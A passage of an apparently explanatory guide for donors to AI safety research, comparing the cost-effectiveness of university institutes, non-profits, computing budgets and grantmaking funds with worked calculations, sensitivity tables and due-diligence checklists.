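- the type of researcher, with a scientist at 1, a professor at 10, and an engineer or doctoral student at 0.1
- ability compared with the average machine-learning researcher
- the relevance of the subject
- productivity compared with the person's peak
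- a discount for time, which makes research a year from now worth 20% less than research today
- the probability that the person still works in AI

A programme's benefit is the number of research years with it minus the number without it. In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist who spends 58 years working on robustness instead of something irrelevant. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years, so the programme adds 11.6 years, or 58 years per $1 million.

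As a baseline, the modellers imagined paying a talented person to work on trojans, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They assumed that this work was ten times as relevant as work on robustness and that the person had ten times the average ability. A scientist's year is therefore worth 10 × 10 = 100, or 84 after small adjustments for time and productivity. A doctoral student's five years are worth only 8.7, because the student counts for a tenth of a scientist, is about half as productive as they will be later, and does much of the work years from now.

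| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a large conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
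| Doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The conference event ranks first because it cost about $15 per person. If a few hundred researchers each shift their work very slightly toward safety for years afterwards, the total effect is large, even though the shift would be hard to detect. The modellers said that most of their inputs were quick guesses, and the Center for AI Safety had run some of the programmes itself. The estimates therefore don't establish that social events are 170 times as cost-effective as funding scientists.

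The baselines affect the choice between a non-profit and a university because they make a scientist nearly five times as cost-effective as a doctoral student. When readers asked where the weights came from, they were told that few students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average student. This is weak evidence, because a scientist has had many more years to collect citations, and some of them will be for papers on which students did much of the work. Another reader found every ability setting in the published code equal to one and asked where the tenfold figure was.

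The result depends almost entirely on that weight. If a student counts for 0.48 of a scientist instead of 0.1, the two are equally cost-effective. Since the student would still be only half as productive as at their peak, a weight of 0.48 means that a typical doctoral student does about a quarter of a scientist's work. Many supervisors would accept that estimate for a good student. Prices matter less, although $50,000 a year is now too low for California. At $80,000, the student's 8.7 years would cost $400,000, which lowers the yield from 35 to 22 per $1 million and raises the break-even weight to 0.77.

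### Trained students

The baseline also assumes that all benefits stop when the funding does. This is a serious omission for a university, because a doctorate is meant to train a researcher as well as produce research. The same modellers expected an average graduate to be worth 0.67 of a scientist, partly because some become professors. With the baseline's tenfold ability and relevance, one year of work on trojans straight after a five-year doctorate would be worth about 22 quality-adjusted years, ignoring the smaller adjustments. A 40% chance that the gift leads the student to do this year of work would therefore roughly double the 8.7 quality-adjusted years.

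The donor should count only careers that the gift changes. A student who arrived determined to work on AI safety would probably have entered the field without the gift, so funding a student who would otherwise have studied computer vision is worth much more to the donor, even if that student's thesis is no better.

Timing can outweigh all of this. Someone who starts a doctorate in the autumn of 2027 will probably finish around 2032. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, research done five years from now is worth about a third as much as research done today. At 30%, it is worth about a sixth. For a donor who expects the important decisions about AI to come before 2030, the training is worth close to nothing, so nearly all the value of funding a student comes from the research done during the doctorate.

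### Credibility and the research next door

A university's name can help research reach people who would ignore a charity. Commenting on Kaj_Sotala's comparison of FHI and the Singularity Institute, one Singularity Institute employee saw the two as complementary, because FHI could publish with Oxford University Press and make the subject more respectable, while the Singularity Institute could try odder things. When GovAI left Oxford ten years later, Larks thought the lost prestige might be the only drawback.

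A marginal gift adds little to a university's credibility. For example, Oxford's reputation did not improve each time the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired another postdoc. Credibility matters more for policy proposals than for technical tests, because a government adviser may care who employs the person proposing a law, while an engineer can run a published test and see whether it works.

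Universities also do a great deal of research that resembles AI safety without being labelled that way. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, while a list of dedicated safety researchers had about 110 names. Leech assumed that a unit of related academic work was worth 80% less than work aimed directly at controlling advanced AI. With that discount and 90,000 academics, universities would match the 110 dedicated researchers if 0.6% of academic AI research were relevant.

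Leech pointed to nine examples from universities, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their behavior. The estimate left out professors' influence on policy, the students they teach and their experience as supervisors, all of which would raise it. But Leech had little confidence in the exact numbers.

Buck Shlegeris, later of Redwood Research, replied that the discount should be much larger. Leech had found nine useful academic ideas in about two decades, but had named two that seemed more important from dedicated safety groups in a single recent year. Shlegeris guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70% of the valuable work. If 2% of the academics worked on related subjects, his guess would imply a discount of about 97%. He thought people rarely solve the central problems of alignment by accident while working on something else.

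Another commenter was unsure whether ignorance of extreme risks made an academic's work 10% or 98% less useful. If the figure is closer to 98%, persuading academics to think about those risks could be very valuable. Others objected that much of the academic work also makes AI more powerful, or that companies would pay for it anyway because they need reliable products. *The role of academia in AI safety* broadly supports Leech's view, arguing that the field needs experts in machine learning more than it needs volunteers.

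Thousands of people already work in this neighbouring field, so a gift for the same work may add very little. The field's size therefore doesn't show that universities are a better place to donate, but it does make redirecting existing researchers more attractive, for example by paying for a workshop. Silva's count of conference papers suggests that academic interest has also grown, as Leech expected, although company researchers wrote some of those papers.

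### Speed, large projects and odd formats

A non-profit can often start work months before a university has finished hiring. For ordinary research, a result that arrives six months earlier is worth about 12% more at the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year. That isn't enough to justify paying four times as much for a researcher. But some work is useful only before a deadline. An evaluation that finishes after a company has released its model, or a briefing that arrives after parliament has voted, may be worth nothing.

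Non-profits are also better suited to projects that need many people to build one thing. A doctoral student has to produce their own thesis, and a postdoc needs first-author papers, so neither gains much from spending two years on software that other people will use. METR can pay its engineers to do it. METR says in its recruitment material that it carried out the first independent safety evaluations of AI models, working informally with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022, and that it helped to develop the safety policies that most large AI companies have since adopted. A count of journal articles would miss most of this work.

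The freedom to publish in any form can make research more useful as well as quicker. Larks's last review described a paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda about systems that learn by imitating a person. A blog post explained that the work addressed mesa-optimisers, trained systems that develop goals of their own. The paper never mentioned them, perhaps because of reviewers, so its readers would have struggled to see why the work mattered.

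A charity is also free to publish nothing if it thinks its results would help someone build dangerous AI. Larks saw no good way for donors to handle this. If they fund secret work on trust, they may end up supporting people who do nothing, and if they refuse, they encourage researchers to reveal things they should keep quiet. Donors to a university rarely have this problem, because researchers there need publications to get their next job.

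### Staff or computing

AI agents can now do much of the programming and many of the routine experiments that used to take up a junior researcher's time. Donors therefore have to compare paying for another researcher with paying for more computing.

Suppose a group has four equally good researchers who cost $100,000 each. With another $100,000, it can either hire a fifth, which would increase its output by about 25%, or spend an extra $25,000 per researcher on AI models and processors. The computing is the better choice if it raises the four researchers' output by more than 25%. That seems likely for researchers who have experiments waiting to run, but not for those who already have more results than they can check.

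Low university salaries also matter less when researchers use a lot of computing. If a postdoc costs $100,000 and a non-profit researcher $400,000, and each uses $10,000 of computing, the non-profit researcher costs 3.7 times as much in total. If each uses $200,000 of computing, the non-profit researcher costs only twice as much. A donor who pays for that much computing has more reason to care who decides how to use it.

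The effect of AI agents on the gap between scientists and students is harder to predict. Agents should narrow it by letting a second-year student run experiments that once needed a team of engineers. But the work that remains, such as choosing a question and noticing when a result is wrong, is what experienced researchers do best. If that becomes most of the job, a weight of 0.1 for a student may be less harsh than it looks. Students may also learn less if they no longer do the routine work.

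Overhead rules can distort a university group's choice between buying and renting computing. If the university charges overhead on rented computing but not on equipment, the group has a reason to buy a server even when renting would suit it better. A non-profit can move money between salaries and computing from month to month, unless its donors have earmarked it.

In the formula, c should include the cost of the computing a researcher needs, and q should reflect what the researcher achieves with it. A donor can ask each group how much it spent on computing per researcher last year, and what it would run first if that budget doubled. A group that can't answer the second question probably needs another good researcher more than a bigger computing budget.

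## A worked comparison of two donations

Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give $1 million to a university institute or an independent non-profit. Both organisations and their figures are invented for illustration. The quality weight q is 1 for both, so a year of relevant work counts the same at either.

The institute charges overhead at 10% of direct costs and can spend 90% of the rest within the period the donor cares about. 20% of the gift displaces other funding. Each researcher costs $150,000 a year and spends 60% of their time on questions the donor considers important. The non-profit has overhead of 15% and can spend everything it receives, but 30% of the gift displaces other funding. Its researchers each cost $250,000 a year and spend 90% of their time on questions the donor considers important.

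| Step | University institute | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Remove overhead | ÷ 1.10 = $909,091 | ÷ 1.15 = $869,565 |
| Keep what it can spend | × 0.90 = $818,182 | × 1.00 = $869,565 |
| Allow for displacement | × 0.80 = $654,545 | × 0.70 = $608,696 |
| Count only relevant time | × 0.60 = $392,727 | × 0.90 = $547,826 |
| Divide by the cost of a researcher-year | ÷ $150,000 = **2.62** | ÷ $250,000 = **2.19** |

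In the table, displaced money has no value. A larger share of the gift reaches relevant research at the non-profit, but the gift buys more of that research at the institute because researchers there cost 40% less. The non-profit buys more if the institute's relevance share is below about 50%.

If another funder spends the displaced money on something half as valuable, the multiplier for displacement is 0.9 at the institute and 0.85 at the non-profit. The results rise to 2.95 and 2.66 relevant researcher-years, and the institute needs a relevance share of about 54% to stay ahead of the non-profit. If displaced money is worth as much as the donor's own, the results are 3.27 and 3.13 and the threshold is 57%. Raising the value of displaced money helps the non-profit more because a larger share of the gift to it displaces other money. Unless noted, displaced money counts at half value in the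 figures below.

### How far each input can move the result

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column gives the value of that input at which the two organisations would tie.

| Input | Estimate | Range | Researcher-years across the range | Tie at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute: overhead | 10% | 5% to 25% | 3.09 to 2.59 | 22% |
| Institute: spendable | 90% | 60% to 100% | 1.96 to 3.27 | 81% |
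| Institute: displacement | 20% | 0% to 40% | 3.27 to 2.62 | 37% |
| Institute: relevance | 60% | 40% to 80% | 1.96 to 3.93 | 54% |
| Institute: researcher-year | $150,000 | $120,000 to $180,000 | 3.68 to 2.45 | $166,000 |
| Non-profit: overhead | 15% | 10% to 25% | 2.78 to 2.45 | 4% |
| Non-profit: spendable | 100% | 80% to 100% | 2.13 to 2.66 | no tie |
| Non-profit: displacement | 30% | 10% to 60% | 2.97 to 2.19 | 12% |
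| Non-profit: relevance | 90% | 80% to 100% | 2.37 to 2.96 | nearly 100% |
| Non-profit: researcher-year | $250,000 | $200,000 to $350,000 | 3.33 to 1.90 | $226,000 |

The institute leads by only 11%, so a small change in any one of several inputs would erase its lead. Two careful people reading the same publications could easily disagree about whether 54% or 60% of the work is relevant. Overhead matters much less, since the institute's rate would have to more than double to erase the lead.

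The institute would produce 0.85 researcher-years if every input took its worst value, and 6.3 if every input took its best. The non-profit would produce between 1.0 and 4.3, a range entirely within the institute's. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst or best at once. If each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, then four times out of five the institute produces between about 1.7 and 3.5 researcher-years and the non-profit between 1.6 and 2.7. The institute produces more about two times in three, which is a weak reason to prefer it slightly. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because problems tend to occur together. For example, a university that delays appointments may also lose its best researchers.

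Displacement could also be far higher than the table allows. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that this research is not severely short of money, whereas political advocacy is. If 70% of the gift displaced other money at both organisations and that money was worth nothing to the donor, $1 million would add only 0.98 researcher-years at the institute and 0.94 at the non-profit. If the donor valued each displaced dollar half as much as a donated dollar, the figures would be 2.13 and 2.03. For a donor who accepts the argument, the choice between the two organisations therefore matters less than what other funders do with the money they save.

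### Better researchers, or a hiring freeze

If the non-profit's researchers achieve 1.5 times as much in a year as the institute's, the non-profit's result rises to 3.99, well above the institute's. If the institute's researchers achieve 1.5 times as much instead, its result is 4.42 and its lead grows from about 0.3 researcher-years to nearly 1.8. The non-profit needs a quality weight of only 1.11 to match the institute, and nobody can measure a researcher's quality that precisely.

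Setting q to 1 for both is also somewhat unfair to the non-profit, because it may pay more to hire better people. If output rose in proportion to cost, its quality weight would be 1.67 and its result 4.43. If a donor knows the person the gift would hire and has good reason to think them exceptional, that should outweigh everything else in the calculation.

If the institute's host university freezes hiring, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did to FHI, and half the money remains unspent, the institute produces 1.64 researcher-years, or 1.45 if displaced money is worth nothing. In either case, the non-profit produces at least 50% more. A 22% chance of such a freeze, on top of the ordinary delays that the 90% allows for, would be enough to make the expected results equal.

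A gift agreement that lets the donor move the unspent $500,000 to the non-profit can recover much of this loss. The transferred money adds 1.33 researcher-years, bringing the total to 2.97. If that work is delayed by two years and discounted at 20% a year, the total is about 2.5, still well above the 1.64 without a transfer.

### Mistakes that change the answer

If the non-profit's $250,000 is its whole budget divided by its number of researchers, then also dividing the gift by 1.15 counts overhead twice. The correct result would be 3.06 researcher-years, so this mistake alone would make the donor choose the wrong organisation.

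The institute's 60% might also be an average that includes work under tied grants. If a new unrestricted gift would pay for someone who spends 85% of their time on relevant questions, the institute's result is 4.17. If the institute has run out of suitable candidates and the next hire would spend only 40% of their time on those questions, the result is 1.96.

Treating displaced money as lost undervalues donations to whichever organisation attracts more funders, and here it increases the institute's lead from 0.28 to 0.43 researcher-years. Giving What We Can took a sensible approach in its 2023 evaluation of a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The evaluators expected gifts to the fund to free some of Longview's resources for its other grants, so they examined those grants as well.

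A $1 million donation earmarked for AI risk still buys 2.95 researcher-years of relevant work if the institute keeps its overall proportions. In that case, a donor who sets the institute's relevance share to 100% because of the earmark would overestimate the figure at 4.91.

### What to request and what to ask

*GiveWell for AI Safety*, an attempt to review AI-safety groups in a week, found that donors on Manifund often have only a group's own funding appeal to go on, and sometimes the fact that other funders have not paid. A donor giving a substantial sum can get more than that by asking for:

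- a budget for the gift, two years' accounts and a list of current grants
- a list of everyone hired in the last three years, including people who have left, with their start dates and the source of their pay
- all papers and reports from the same period
- the department's written approval for any new university post, or the non-profit's current plan as its board approved it

Five questions cover most of what the documents leave out:

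1. What would you do with this money that you will not do without it?
2. Who else might pay for it, and what happened to the last post you could not afford?
3. When would the work start, and who could delay or stop it?
4. What did each of your last few hires spend the past year on?
5. What is the best argument against giving you this money?

The last question comes from *Longview Philanthropy's Grantmaking*. Longview gives donors the best case against each grant it recommends, along with numerical predictions of what the grant will achieve. It also looks into the recipient's governance and asks about major changes ahead, which could reveal that a team plans to leave its university. A donor can easily make similar predictions, for instance by writing down a 70% chance that the new researcher starts within six months. Longview later asks whether it would make the same grant again, which is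 hard to answer honestly without a record of the original expectations.

Forecasts can help donors estimate who else would pay. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran its AI forecaster on 18 AI-safety proposals in 2026. For each, it estimated the chance of a specific outcome, such as outside groups building on the work, if the donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. The estimate for no gift allowed for other donors stepping in. Full funding raised the estimated chance by 3 to 31 percentage points. For Timaeus, $589,000 raised it only from 46% to 49%, while for the Center on Long-Term Risk, $400,000 raised it from 38% to 55%.

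Comparing the chances with and without the gift is the right method, but the numbers deserve little weight. The company sells the tool, did not contact the applicants, and chose a different outcome for each group. Its ranking also ignores cost. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, came 13th with a gain of 10 points, but had the largest gain per dollar because it needed only $50,000. A small gain also does not prove high displacement, because a group's existing staff may produce the outcome anyway.

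Asking what would not happen without a donation can create bad incentives. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times, warns against thinking purely about the next dollar. He points out that donors who fund only what would otherwise collapse reward organisations for putting their best work at risk and punish those that protect it. A donor who gives every year can avoid this by agreeing to cover a fair share of a good plan, without waiting to see whether anyone else will.

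### Rating hires and papers

The relevance share is the input most worth checking at a university institute, and two people can estimate it fairly cheaply:

1. Write down what counts as relevant, with an example of work that scores 1, 0.5 and 0. Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, settled on AI policy before reviewing any organisations. A donor with that focus might score most technical research near zero.
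2. List the last six to ten hires, including those who left, and their papers and reports. If there are more than about 20 papers, choose 20 at random.
3. Give both raters the same facts, but not the donor's opinion or the organisation's account of why the work matters.
4. Have each rater score every paper alone, and then estimate what fraction of each person's time went to relevant work.
5. Let the raters discuss any score on which they differ by more than 0.3, and revise it if they wish. Keep the original scores.
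6. Average the scores of the hires whose pay came from the same kind of money as the proposed gift, weighting each by the time the organisation paid for.

The final figure comes from the estimates of time, not the paper scores. Suppose six people worked equally long. One rater gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which averages 0.53. The other gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which averages 0.60. The institute narrowly loses the $1 million comparison on the first average and wins it on the second. Because there are only six people and their scores vary widely, the standard error of each average is more than 0.1, so the donor should use a range of at least 0.45 to 0.7.

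An experiment with real grants supports keeping the original scores. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to compare the value of nine grants, some to universities such as Oxford and Stanford and some to non-profits such as MIRI and Ought. The researchers first compared the grants in pairs and, separately, compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category. The two methods often gave ranges that did not overlap, even for the same person and the same grant. A rater's first number can therefore depend heavily on how the question is asked, which is a good reason to use one scale and fixed examples.

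After an hour's discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. Sempere considers this weak evidence of accuracy, since people can converge by learning something or by feeling pressure to conform. Agreement was also easy to reach on some grants, such as one for which a researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with almost any other estimate. The briefing mixed in some of Sempere's own opinions, which Sempere would now separate from the facts.

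The researchers were judging total value, which is harder to estimate than relevance. Many attributed most of the value to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. One attributed 71% of the total to the AI governance work at Oxford that later became GovAI. If groups differ that much, choosing the right group matters far more than the institute's 11% lead over the non-profit.

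Sempere also tried to estimate directly how much GovAI reduces the risk of extinction. A quick calculation gave 0.08%, although its listed inputs multiply to 0.16%, and a version with ranges gave 0.52%. Spreads like this are part of the reason the formula stops at researcher-years and doesn't estimate risk reduction.

### How much checking a gift justifies

Sempere's exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 person-hours per grant, and Sempere recommends slower methods for important decisions. A decision's importance depends mainly on the size of the gift, as Mowshowitz also advises.

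The ranges in the $1 million comparison give a rough upper limit on how much to spend checking the inputs. A donor who learned every input exactly would switch from the institute to the non-profit about a third of the time. The average gain would be about 0.16 researcher-years, or 6% of what the gift buys. Real checking might achieve half that gain, so it is worth spending up to about 3% of the gift on it. At $100 an hour, that gives the following limits on hours of checking.

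| Gift | Time worth spending | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 to 2 hours | Ask what the money would pay for and whether someone is ready to start, or use a fund |
| $100,000 | about 30 hours | Request the documents, ask all five questions, and rate the last six hires with a friend |
| $10 million | about 3,000 hours | Pay two expert raters, interview former staff and the head of the department, and negotiate instalments |

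At the rates in the example, $5,000 pays for about 29 hours of relevant research at the institute or 27 at the non-profit. The better choice gains only about two hours of research, so a donor who spends a weekend deciding has probably used more time than the choice could gain. Spending longer is reasonable for someone who is choosing among many groups or suspects that one of them is doing harm, because a better choice could then gain more.

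An estimate for a $10 million gift must also account for how the inputs change as the organisation grows. The *Survival and Flourishing Fund's SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement (2025)* describes a suitable method. For each applicant, recommenders specify a marginal utility function, which shows how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding.

A donor can divide a $10 million gift into slices and estimate what each one buys. The non-profit might turn the first $2 million into 2.66 researcher-years per million, the next $3 million into 2 per million and the last $5 million into 1 per million. The whole gift buys about 16 researcher-years, or 1.6 per million, but the last $5 million would buy more at almost any competent group that can still hire. Mowshowitz puts an organisation in the highest category of funding need if it could use more than about $2 million,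 so a donor with $10 million will often need several recipients.

### When to give through a fund

A donor should consider a fund when proper checking would cost too much or when they know nobody in the field. EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that funds hear about small projects before other donors do, see enough applications to compare them, and spread the cost of due diligence and payments over many grants. It was raising money for a new fund at the time, but it concedes that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities themselves.

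Like Larks, Mowshowitz expects large funders to have already funded the obvious choices, and so thinks the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge. Mowshowitz considers organisations that regrant money a reasonable choice for donors without such knowledge, especially for small gifts.

Some individual donors rely almost entirely on personal judgement. *My 2025 donations so far (2025)* lists $100,000 to Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong website, and $50,000 to a research group led by Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI. The donor made both gifts largely out of respect for the thinking of Lightcone's Oliver Habryka and of Kulveit. In the formula's terms, this donor had strong views about q and trusted the recipients with the rest. The approach works well for someone who can judge research, but it favours people the donor already knows. It also leaves displacement unexamined.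 This donor had not known that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching gifts to Lightcone.

Small donors currently have few funds with a tested record. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after giving just under $35 million through more than 820 grants. *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers did not pass on the name because the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and starts with about $1 million. Its grants will typically be below $150,000 and go mainly to early-stage projects. A donor whose estimate favours an established university institute is therefore unlikely to fund one by giving to the new fund.

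Longview is also closing its fund for the general public, which had granted over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors, an average of roughly $1,750 each. Longview does better work advising major donors, according to *Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund*. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to ordinary donors, had relied on both closing funds for its Risks and Resilience Fund. It approached eight replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans more evaluations in early 2027, according to *Giving What We Can's Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. A donor who wants an independent assessment of an AI fund may therefore do best to wait a few months.

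Larger donors have better options. Longview advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and looks for projects that the biggest funders are unlikely to pay for in full, which should keep displacement low. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the threshold at $1 million a year, so a donor near the lower figure may want to check first whether they qualify. Longview also runs a private fund and offers its report on past grants to people considering gifts of over $100,000, according to *Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund*.

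The largest donors can use Habryka's new Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides which evaluators to trust. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, which removes much of the incentive to wait for someone else to pay. The platform normally charges 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluators, so using it is worthwhile if the projects it finds are only about 5% better than those the donor would have chosen alone. Its first round was due to distribute between $15 million and $25 million.

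Someone with $5,000 who still wants to choose a recipient personally could enter a donor lottery, which the AISafety.com *Donation guide* suggested in June 2025. Participants pool their money, and one of them wins the right to direct all of it. Each participant's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so a $5,000 donor has a 5% chance in a $100,000 lottery. Only the winner needs to do the 30 hours of checking, which works out to an average of an hour and a half for each $5,000 donor.
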